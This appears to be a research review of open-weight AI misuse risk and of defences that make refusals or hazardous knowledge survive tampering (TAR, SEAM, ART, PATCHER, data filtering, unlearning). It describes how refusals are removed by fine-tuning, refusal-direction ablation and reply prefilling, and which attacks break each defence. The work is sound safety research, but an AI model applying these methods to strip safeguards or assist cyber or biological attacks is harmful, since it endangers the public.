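People can also find new flaws without AI. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), researchers can already find many of the flaws that advanced models such as Mythos find, and the models often cost more and are harder to get than other methods. That argument is weaker for an open-weight model, which anyone can get. It also doesn't establish how many people have the skill to find such flaws themselves. This matters because an expert who saves a few weeks gains much less from a model than a gang that could never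 have done the work without one.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that looking at single tasks misses the main danger. In his view, no single task limits most of the criminal economy, but a private AI agent could help with many tasks in turn. One person could manage a team of these agents as they broke into a network, stayed there and spread to other machines. The simulated attacks test something like this, and GLM-5.3 completed only a minority of them. The existing market in criminal tools is therefore a good reason to expect little added risk from advice and phishing text, but a weaker reason to expect little from agents that carry out an attack themselves.

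### Does the lack of reported attacks show that the danger is small?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, responded to Anthropic on 6 October in "The cyber risk discourse is broken". According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, although its weights had been available for more than a month. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

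This is a serious objection. Copies without refusals were online within days, and criminals had strong reasons to try them. Security companies would have gained a lot of attention by catching the first major attack. If attackers were held back mainly by an inability to write exploits, one might expect some visible damage by then. The absence of such damage fits the view that attackers lack other things, such as a way into a particular network or the patience to run an operation. It also counts against predictions of immediate catastrophe. A ban, meanwhile, would disadvantage many harmless users.

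The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence of safety if investigators are unlikely to trace an attack to the model. Anthropic itself documented the cases of AI-run hacking that Saxe cites, but no provider keeps records of what a private copy does, and exploits don't normally show which model wrote them. Victims may also take months to notice a break-in, or never report it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers had used GLM-5.3 in ten serious attacks by early October, and that each had a 5% chance of being publicly linked to the model by then. The chance that none had been linked would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. With 100 attacks, it would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The absence of public links is therefore good evidence against many attacks but poor evidence against a few. Someone who had thought zero and ten attacks equally likely should now put the chance of zero at only about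 63%.

If each attack had a 50% chance of being traced, the lack of any traced attack would be strong evidence against even ten having happened, since the chance of all ten going untraced is about 0.1% (0.5^10). The argument therefore depends mostly on the chance of tracing an attack, which nobody knows. Lambert's observation also covers less than six weeks, so it is some evidence of how quickly harm followed the release, but much weaker evidence of what people will do with the model over several years.

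### The benefit to defenders

Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. Defenders at organisations selected for Anthropic's programme used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. An open-weight model offers some of that ability to people outside the programme, including companies that won't send private code to a provider. It also won't block honest security workers who need to write an exploit but haven't gone through a provider's vetting.

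Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw. ExploitBench tests this situation by giving the model the patch along with the vulnerable program. A model that does well on this test is especially dangerous to organisations that update slowly, such as a hospital with old equipment. Defenders as a whole could still benefit while these organisations become less safe.

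A newsletter from Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on security. Better security is worth having whichever side is right about marginal risk. But even if every model eventually spreads, a delay of several months has some value to defenders who use it to fix flaws.

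### Why the hacking results don't carry over to biology

AISI says its comparison covers only hacking and does not support conclusions about other abilities. One reason is that models can practise some skills more easily than others. A program either works or fails, usually within seconds, so a developer can have a model practise hacking millions of times and mark the results automatically. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 with this kind of practice. A laboratory experiment takes days or weeks and needs materials and a person to carry it out. An open-weight model that has nearly caught up at hacking may be much further behind in biology, or closer, depending on what its developer trained it to do.

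The tests also measure different things, because an exploit that runs in a test environment is a finished product, while a model's answer about a virus is advice that a person still has to carry out. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. That makes the best models' written advice a concern, but it doesn't show how often a novice who followed it would succeed.

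Refusals also differ by subject. GLM-5.2 never refused to develop exploits as an agent, but it refused some sensitive biology questions. It answered fewer of these questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but many more than the US models. CAISI scored the answers for compliance and detail but did not check whether they were correct.

Good advice could make more of a difference to someone planning a biological attack than to someone who wants ransomware, because ransomware can be bought and there is no comparable open market in biological weapons. But the laboratory work may stop most people whatever advice they get. The lack of reported attacks is even weaker evidence of low risk here than it is for hacking, because biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would be normal even if a model had made them considerably more likely.

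## Can refusal training be made to withstand modification?

Ordinary refusals are so easy to remove that several research groups have tried to build ones that survive tampering. Proud and Fram point out that no change to the weights can rule out a harmful ability, because an attacker with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch. A developer can only try to make the ability hard to recover.

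### What the safeguard has to achieve

Proud and Fram state the goal as two conditions. Call the original weights θ₀ and the weights with the safeguard θ. In slightly simplified notation, the safeguard has to satisfy

loss of useful ability from θ₀ to θ ≤ ε

and

max over a ∈ A(B), f ∈ F of M_f(a(θ)) ≤ τ.

A(B) contains every attack a that someone could carry out with a budget of B, and F contains every way f of asking the model for help. M_f(a(θ)) is the model's performance on harmful tasks after the attack. In words, whatever an attacker does within the budget, and however they then ask, harmful performance must stay at or below a threshold τ. The safeguard itself must cost the model no more than ε in useful ability. (The full version also allows for rounding, since people often run a model at lower numerical precision than its developer used in training.)

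Suppose a developer tests harmful knowledge with four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, and chooses τ = 30%, ε = 3 percentage points and B = $10,000. A thousand attacks leave the model's score at 25%, but one that costs $9,000 raises it to 60%. The safeguard has failed, because an attacker will use the attack that works. It would also have failed if nobody could break it but the model had lost ten percentage points on ordinary tests.

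A claim that a safeguard is durable means little without a stated limit on the attacker's resources. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes a comparison with the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can then decide whether 15 minutes is enough, without assuming that the safe will never open.

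A safeguard that makes accidental damage from fine-tuning rarer is useful even if a determined attacker can defeat it. But a safeguard meant to prevent someone from using a model to cause mass casualties fails if it stops most attackers but not the most capable one.

### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of the best-known defences, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts it so that the attacks are less effective.

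TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful examples for 64 steps, then measures how harmful the copy has become. The developer then works out how to change the original weights so that the same attack would have produced a safer copy. Calculating this exactly would require tracing every weight's effect through all 64 steps, which takes too much computing. The developer instead treats the attack's total effect on the weights as a fixed shift and works out which starting weights would be safer after that shift. The developer averages the result over several simulated attacks, changes the original weights slightly, and begins the next round.

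Training tries to minimise a quantity called the loss. For TAR it is

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ).

E is the average over the simulated attacks. When the aim is to protect refusals, L_TR is low if the attacked copy is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer, so TAR trains the model towards refusals that survive the attack. L_retain is low if the unattacked model still handles harmless text well and its internal activity stays close to what it was. The two λs set the weight of each term.

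Tamirisa and colleagues mostly used TAR to suppress hazardous knowledge. They tested a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemistry and hacking. The unprotected model answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly. With TAR it scored 28%, and after 26 different fine-tuning attacks it scored 35% on average. With four other methods, it scored between 61% and 66% after the attacks. On chemistry and hacking, the TAR model's average score after tampering stayed below 30%, close to guessing.

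The gain for refusals was much smaller. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model answered an average of 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the model with ordinary refusal training. The paper's claim that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of steps therefore depends mainly on the knowledge tests.

### Making harmful training backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes SEAM, a method intended to produce a model that an attacker cannot retrain without ruining it.

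Training follows gradients. For a given set of examples, the gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's error fastest, and each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Let g_a be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for harmless ones. SEAM includes this term in its loss:

L_sd(θ) = sim(g_a(θ), g_b(θ)).

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Minimising the term pushes the gradients to point in opposite directions.

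Suppose an attacker then takes one small training step of size η on harmful examples, which changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg_a. The model's error on harmless examples changes by approximately

−η × |g_a| × |g_b| × sim(g_a, g_b).

Each step towards harmful answers slightly reduces the model's error on harmless tasks if the similarity is positive, but increases it if SEAM has made the similarity negative. The formula illustrates the idea but doesn't guarantee that the effect will last through a long attack, because the approximation holds only for small steps and both gradients change as the weights do.

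The full loss has two more parts. One pushes the model away from harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which in practice also keeps its other abilities stable.

Wang and colleagues reported that SEAM lowered a Llama 2 model's average score on four ability tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. The model stayed harmless after mild fine-tuning on harmful data, while strong fine-tuning pushed its average ability below 30%, close to guessing on some tests. The researchers counted the model as compromised if its harmfulness score rose above 10% while its ability stayed above 30%, and none of the attacks in their main comparison met both conditions.

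In another test, the attacker trained on types of harm that SEAM had not covered. The weakest attack produced a harmfulness score of 11.7%, well below the unprotected model's 27.1%, and left the model's ability at 49.7%. The researchers acknowledged that an attacker might design training that pursues a harmful goal while preserving the model's abilities, and that they had not tried SEAM on very large models.

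### Why a good average is not enough

TAR's loss is an average over attacks the developer anticipated, but the definition requires a safeguard to withstand even the worst attack the budget allows. A safeguard can therefore do well on average and still fail, either because one of the anticipated attacks works or because the attacker uses one the developer did not anticipate.

A low average success rate doesn't rule out an attack that always works. If 27 attacks fail completely and a 28th always succeeds, the average is 3.6%. TAR's biosecurity results are a milder example. Of the 26 attacks, 18 left the model at 30% or below, but six got it above 50%, and the best reached 68%, less than three points short of the unprotected model. The average was 35%, yet an attacker who could try all 26 would recover nearly all of the lost performance. TAR held up better in chemistry and hacking, where the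 best attacks reached 38% and 36%, compared with 48% and 46% without protection.

The average also depends on which attacks the testers include. Qi, Wei and colleagues examined an earlier version of the TAR paper, which listed 28 attacks. For biosecurity, 20 of them fine-tuned the model on the same collection of text with different settings. Only two trained a small add-on instead of all the weights, and those two broke the safeguard. Adding more variations of a failed attack lowers the average without making the safeguard any harder to break.

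A developer could compute the loss from the worst simulated attack instead of averaging over all of them. This would deal with attacks the developer anticipated, but it would take more computing. Attacks missing from the simulation would still not affect the training.

### What happened when other researchers tried

Qi, Wei and colleagues first repeated three attacks from TAR's biosecurity tests, using the original researchers' code. They ran each attack five times, shuffling the training examples each time. In the original paper, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the new ones, so they weren't misreported. But for each of the three attacks, the best of the five runs scored more than 60%.

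In the MIT thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) also found that TAR made the model harder to tamper with than an unprotected one, but that the same attack succeeded from some starting points and failed from others. Anyone with the weights can repeat an attack, check the results and keep the best result.

A second defence, RepNoise, did no better. It pushes a model's internal activity on harmful text towards random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In the repeated runs, the most successful attacks at two of the three training settings made the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples also restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions.

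The score also depended on how the questions were asked, as the definition's F suggests. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% on biosecurity questions in the standard test format. When Qi, Wei and colleagues asked it the same questions in an ordinary chat and read its full answers, it scored over 45% without any tampering. A later version fixed this problem but still recovered much of its biosecurity score after training on text that TAR was supposed to leave alone, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights. The researchers suspect that TAR works largely by making the first few steps of retraining unstable, which an attacker can get around.

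In tests by Hossain and colleagues, TAR modestly lowered the worst harmfulness score. They note that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best ones last several hundred.

### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM both assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model, but someone who only wants answers to questions the model already understands may not need to. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two attacks that involve no further training. One removes the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified, and the other supplies the opening words of the model's reply. They used models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and three standard collections of harmful requests (BeaverTails, AdvBench and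 HarmBench).

According to the paper's abstract, the attacks raised success rates on protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The lowest rate was for a Llama model with 1 billion weights protected with TAR, and the highest was for one with 8 billion weights protected with SEAM. On the larger model, the two defences behaved differently once the refusal direction was gone.

| Safeguard (8-billion-weight Llama) | BeaverTails, before and after | AdvBench, before and after | HarmBench, before and after | General knowledge test, before the attack |
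|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% | 47.4% |

SEAM gave hardly any protection on two of the three collections. Its trap depends on the attacker training the model on harmful examples, which this attack does not do. The altered SEAM model still scored 61.5% on the general knowledge test, so it had lost its refusals without the trap destroying its general abilities.

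TAR did much better in this comparison, but the table contradicts the abstract, which gives a starting rate of under 10%. In the table, the TAR model answered 29% of the HarmBench requests before any attack, four times the rate for the model with ordinary refusal training. This may not be due to chance, since Qi, Wei and colleagues had also found that a TAR model answered some harmful requests that the original model refused.

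Other figures in the paper make TAR's lead less certain. A second table lists the attack success rate against TAR on HarmBench as 77% instead of 33%, apparently for the same attack. In an experiment with a different setup, the rate on BeaverTails was 83% instead of 26%. TAR still beat SEAM in both cases, but by about 15 points instead of 47 or 60.

The way Kuo and colleagues counted successes also favours the attacker. They made up to 96 altered versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version gave a harmful reply. With one version, chosen in advance using other requests, the success rate against SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails, 84% on AdvBench and 8% on HarmBench. That is closer to what someone would get from downloading a single modified copy. But an attacker who has the weights can easily try ten versions, which raised the rates to 70%, 96% and 93%.

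A safeguard that only makes a model's refusals harder to remove leaves the harmful knowledge in its weights, so the safeguard can fail whenever someone finds a new way past the refusals.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study for the machine learning conference ICML, reached a similar conclusion with different models: an ordinary Qwen model, a model that had received safety training from an early stage, and a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Attacks that involved no training substantially increased the share of harmful replies. The study recommends that developers test a model against prompts, interference with its internal activity and changes to its weights before releasing it.

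Conversely, hardening refusals against removal of the refusal direction does not seem to protect them from fine-tuning. Proud and Fram found that refusals hardened this way largely survived the removal attack but were gone after eight steps of fine-tuning.

### Adding the missing attack to the training

Kuo and colleagues also proposed a fix, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which developers can add to an existing safeguard. ART simulates removing the refusal direction during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. It lowered the success rates of the two attacks, used separately or together, by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

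Combining ART with TAR on the 8-billion-weight Llama model gave the best result against both kinds of attack. Fine-tuning then succeeded on 43% of requests, down from 50% with TAR alone and 77% with neither. Removing the refusal direction succeeded on 67%, down from 83% with TAR alone and 99% with neither. ART alone did not help against fine-tuning. SEAM was designed to resist fine-tuning but hardly helped in the same experiment, where fine-tuning succeeded on 73% of requests. Kuo and colleagues had trained SEAM on different examples from those its developers used, which may partly explain this.

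Another approach is to simulate stronger attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, which simulates longer fine-tuning than TAR does. To keep the cost down, it computes the total shift δ that an attack causes in the weights and reuses it for many training steps. Its loss is

α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ),

where L is low if the model gives safe replies. PATCHER therefore trains the model to be safe both as released and after the attack has moved its weights by δ. The accompanying analysis suggests that the training signal becomes less accurate as the real attack gets longer than the simulated one. The attacker, of course, decides how long the real attack is.

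The researchers tested PATCHER on a small Qwen model, using three sets of harmful training examples and three collections of test requests. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded on 16% to 71% of requests with PATCHER, 25% to 76% with ordinary safety training, and 72% to 97% with TAR. PATCHER did best in all nine combinations, but how much it helped depended on which examples the attacker used. On the AdvBench requests, it reduced the success rate from 56% to 18% against one training set, but only from 76% to 71% against another. An attacker who tried all three sets would therefore do nearly as well against PATCHER as against an ordinary model.

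Defences that work by slowing down harmful training may also have a limit. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) developed a method that provably slows such training as long as nobody is trying to get around it. They then proved that an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training by making the model larger, with only a linear increase in size. The result covers a broad class of methods, including their own, and they conclude that researchers will have to find safeguards that work in some other way. It doesn't rule out such safeguards or show that every attacker would have the necessary knowledge.

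### What ordinary users lose

The second condition in the definition, the limit on how much usefulness the model loses, has been almost as hard to meet as the first. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, found that it reduced scores on general knowledge outside the protected subject by 10.6 percentage points on average. The version that protects refusals lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. They considered the 6.3 a sign that the model had largely kept its abilities, because some fairly capable open-weight models scored lower.

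Kuo and colleagues measured a larger loss. TAR lowered the 8-billion-weight Llama model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.0% to 47.4%, so a developer using it would lose much of what made the model worth releasing. SEAM lowered the score on the same test by five points, compared with less than one point when its developers tried it on an older model. Both defences also made the model refuse harmless instructions more often, though still less than 3% of the time.

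Some losses are easy to miss because they affect a small group of users. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that the later TAR model, which no longer revealed biosecurity knowledge in chat, had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. A biology student would notice this at once, but it would barely change an average score across dozens of school and university subjects.

ART shows the same trade-off in a smaller model. A Gemma model with 1 billion weights refused none of the harmless instructions in the test without ART, and 11% with it. But adding ART to TAR reduced refusals of harmless instructions from 13.5% to 5%, so more protection does not always mean more of these refusals.

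These drawbacks also affect security. A company choosing between a protected model and a more capable one with ordinary refusals will often choose the more capable one, and so will an attacker. A safeguard that makes a model unattractive to everyone protects people only if no equally capable alternative is available.

### Is it worth raising the cost?

People who work on these defences can reply that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. Fewer people will tamper with a model if it takes a specialist a week than if anyone with a laptop can do it in an evening. Qi, Wei and colleagues, who broke both safeguards they examined, accept that such methods may still make attacks harder in some cases.

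The benefit should be greatest against unskilled attackers who rely on automated removal programs. If a safeguard defeats those programs, these attackers have to wait until someone more skilled publishes a modified copy. The protection ends once a good modified copy is easy to find, however hard the original was to break.

Sharing also spreads the cost of removing a safeguard across everyone who uses the modified copy. If a better safeguard raises that cost from $1,000 to $100,000 and 1,000 people use the same copy, the cost is still only $100 per person. The higher cost helps if it deters everyone from removing the safeguard or delays the first good copy by months.

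A delay of months would help defenders considerably. AISI estimates that they now have four to seven months to fix flaws before similar hacking abilities become available without refusals. A safeguard that lasted six months would roughly double that time, provided no other developer released an equally capable model with weaker protection in the meantime.

A safeguard may also become easier to remove for reasons unrelated to its design. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AI models can help with the engineering work this takes. A defence that only a specialist can break today may be breakable next year by anyone with a capable coding assistant, even though the released weights have not changed.

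Most studies don't measure costs in a way that would show whether refusal training can be made to withstand modification. They usually count fine-tuning steps, which can be very cheap. If each step costs one cent, a defence that raises the number needed from 5 to 500 makes the attack a hundred times more expensive, but it still costs only $5. Counting steps also doesn't measure the skill an attacker needs or account for attacks that don't involve training.

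In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) improve on the usual before-and-after comparison by testing a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each point they multiply a safety score by a score for general ability, then combine the results. A model whose safeguards last 400 steps scores higher than one whose safeguards fail after 50, even if both models end up equally harmful.

TAR came last of the 11 models tested, with a combined score of 0.145, compared with 0.316 for an ordinary Llama model. Its safety score was excellent, at 0.917, but its ability score was only 0.144, lower than guessing would normally achieve on such tests. A defender may want a model to stop working while someone is tampering with it, but the combined score counts this as a failure, just as it does when the model was already useless to honest users before the attack. Judging a safeguard like SEAM would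 require reporting the two cases separately.

A more convincing test would randomly assign people the same model with or without the extra safeguard. Both specialists and novices would take part, and all could use AI assistants and any kind of attack within a fixed budget. The testers would record how much time and money each person needed to produce a model that exceeded τ on harmful tasks and was still usable. They would report the fastest and typical successes at each skill level, and would count repairing a collapsed model as a success.

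If the novices took much longer with the protected model, and the specialists needed enough extra time to delay a shared copy, the safeguard would have proved useful even if it could eventually be removed. After release, researchers could check this result by recording when the first working modified copy appeared and how well it performed. None of the studies of TAR and SEAM measured attackers' effort in this way. They give good reason to doubt that either safeguard would stop a competent attacker, but much less information about how many other people it would discourage.

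## Does it work better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model?

Most tamper-resistant training leaves harmful knowledge in the weights and tries to stop people from getting at it. A developer can also try to produce a model that lacks the knowledge. If someone strips the refusals from such a model, it will comply with harmful requests, but its answers will lack the dangerous information.

To filter training data, a developer has to decide what to leave out before an expensive training run, and may have to repeat the run if the filter turns out to be bad. Unlearning happens after training, so the developer can wait until tests show that the model has a dangerous ability. This would make unlearning much more convenient than filtering if it worked.

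### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some of the models, they first removed text related to biological threats from the training data.

Their filter had two stages. First, a program checked each document for terms from a list that another language model had compiled from papers on hazardous biology. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and were kept. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then check the rest and remove those it classified as hazardous. The researchers estimate that the classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

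The researchers preferred to remove too much text rather than too little. They filtered the main part of the training data with the list of terms alone, which removed 8.4% of the documents, many of them harmless. For one version of the model, they used the classifier in the last part of training, which reduced the share removed there from 9.4% to 5%.

To measure what the models knew, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so the team dropped the ones that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension or subjects other than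 biology.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training.

One of those defences was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles soon undid it but did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own purposes is therefore unlikely to add that knowledge by accident, whereas it can easily remove a model's refusals by accident.

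The filtered models could still use hazardous information if someone gave it to them. The researchers used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even then, so the two defences complement each other. But no model, even with both defences, resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it and also supplied the abstract.

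O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false texts still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### What it costs to teach the missing knowledge

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps costs about $50 in computing, and that an attacker could reverse the Deep Ignorance filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand.

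Both estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable text to train on, and getting that text may be the harder part. WMDP's questions and the accompanying papers reportedly cost more than $200,000, and they are only a stand-in for text that teaches someone to make a weapon, which would probably be harder to get. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how much effort an effective collection would take.

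In their own experiments, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion weights and left viral proteins out of the training data. These models learn from sequences of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from sentences, and biologists use them to predict, for example, the effect of a mutation. The larger filtered models were clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but about as good with other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which are free to obtain, restored almost all of the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model.

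Most such sequences are in public databases, so an attacker would not have to write or buy anything. But when the researchers removed only some viral families, training on other viruses did not make up the gap, and the effect was mostly limited to the removed families. They see this as encouraging for proposals to restrict access to the most dangerous biological data. Filtering protects a model much better if the removed text is also hard to find elsewhere.

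### More precise filters and active suppression

Removing whole documents from the training data discards harmless text and misses hazardous sentences in documents about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Developers can then keep the model from learning to predict the flagged tokens, or replace them with blanks.

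They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. With the flagged tokens blanked out, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computing. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse than usual on biology and about the same as usual on other subjects.

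*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) added active suppression to filtering, also using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, so that the model got worse at predicting them. A model with about 1 billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million with document filtering alone and 0.23 million with token filtering.

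That is a twentyfold improvement over document filtering, but 2 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the text the model was trained on. It is also far less than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two figures measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much text the model needed to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, which it can get better at partly by picking up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer specialist questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and tested the model on medical questions, DETER kept its lead over document filtering but not over token filtering.

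### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data of gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the company reused filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. To see whether the cut made a difference, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. They trained both models to stop refusing, and the two then did about equally well on biology tests.

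The researchers concluded that reducing the biology data had no substantial effect. This is good evidence that a light filter has little effect on a large model, but weaker evidence about a thorough filter, because halving a dataset is very different from removing it. If 1,000 documents explain a technique, a model trained on 500 of them will probably still learn it. The two models may also have differed in other ways that affected their biology scores, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with and without the filter.

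Much larger models may nevertheless need stricter filtering. The controlled experiments in *Deep Ignorance* used models with 6.9 billion weights, while the larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether bigger models need more extensive filters, since they learn more from each example. They say it is also unclear whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text that a filter lets through. A filter that misses one dangerous document in a hundred might be good enough for a small model but not for a large one.

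The trends in smaller models mostly suggest the opposite. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same with proteins. But their results on retraining differed. Relative to the size of the original training run, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover in Rathi and Radford's experiments and more in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments.

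Developers of leading models could settle much of this, but they have published few details. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several had mentioned filtering hazardous text, but none had said exactly what or how much they had removed, or how they had checked the result. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, has since endorsed the approach in a document it wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, but adds that research has not yet established which training content leads to which abilities.

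### Facts, attitudes and hacking

Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering can durably limit a model's knowledge of a whole scientific field, but works less well on narrow scientific topics, or on tendencies such as using toxic language or going along with harmful requests.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, and those facts appear in a small part of its training data, but it doesn't need them to be rude or to agree to a request. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Some earlier studies found that models trained on cleaner text were easier to jailbreak in certain ways, perhaps because they had been trained on fewer examples of what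 they were supposed to avoid.

A model with no knowledge of a dangerous subject can still learn to refuse questions about it, but this seems to depend on how the training data was filtered. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered the others. The model trained on filtered documents did much worse, and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a filtered model learns to refuse what it doesn't recognise. If so, it could not easily separate two unfamiliar subjects and refuse only one.

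Hacking is a difficult case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A programmer who fixes a flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it. Removing everything about exploits from the training data would make a model worse at writing secure code, and keeping only the defensive material would still teach it much of what attackers know. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

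Filtering text may also fail to stop a model from learning dangerous skills through practice. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws this way, and a model that can program well could learn a lot about breaking programs without reading about it. An attacker could train a filtered model the same way without first collecting hazardous documents, since running the program shows whether an attack worked. This takes more computing power and skill than fine-tuning on a few examples, but an organised group might have both.

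In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to give only some users access to such knowledge. They add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. Text about virology, for example, always trains the virology module but only sometimes trains the shared part of the model, so much of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. Deleting the module leaves a model that behaves much like one trained on filtered data. A developer could publish the weights without the cybersecurity module and host the complete model for vetted defenders.

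The method closely matched data filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and five versions of a model took about as much computation to train as one. But the researchers measured cybersecurity knowledge by how well the model predicted the text of research papers, which is a very different task from breaking into a network. Their simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of text for retraining, and they expect that an attacker with much more could recover some of the missing knowledge. Defenders who need to run the model privately would also have to do without the module.

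### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning has a worse record than filtering. Many unlearning methods suppress a model's answers without removing what it knows. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject towards a random pattern. Their largest RMU model started out worse at medicine than the models trained on filtered data. But to catch up with an ordinary model, it needed only one-thirteenth as much retraining as the model with blanked-out tokens, and two-thirds as much as the model trained on filtered documents.

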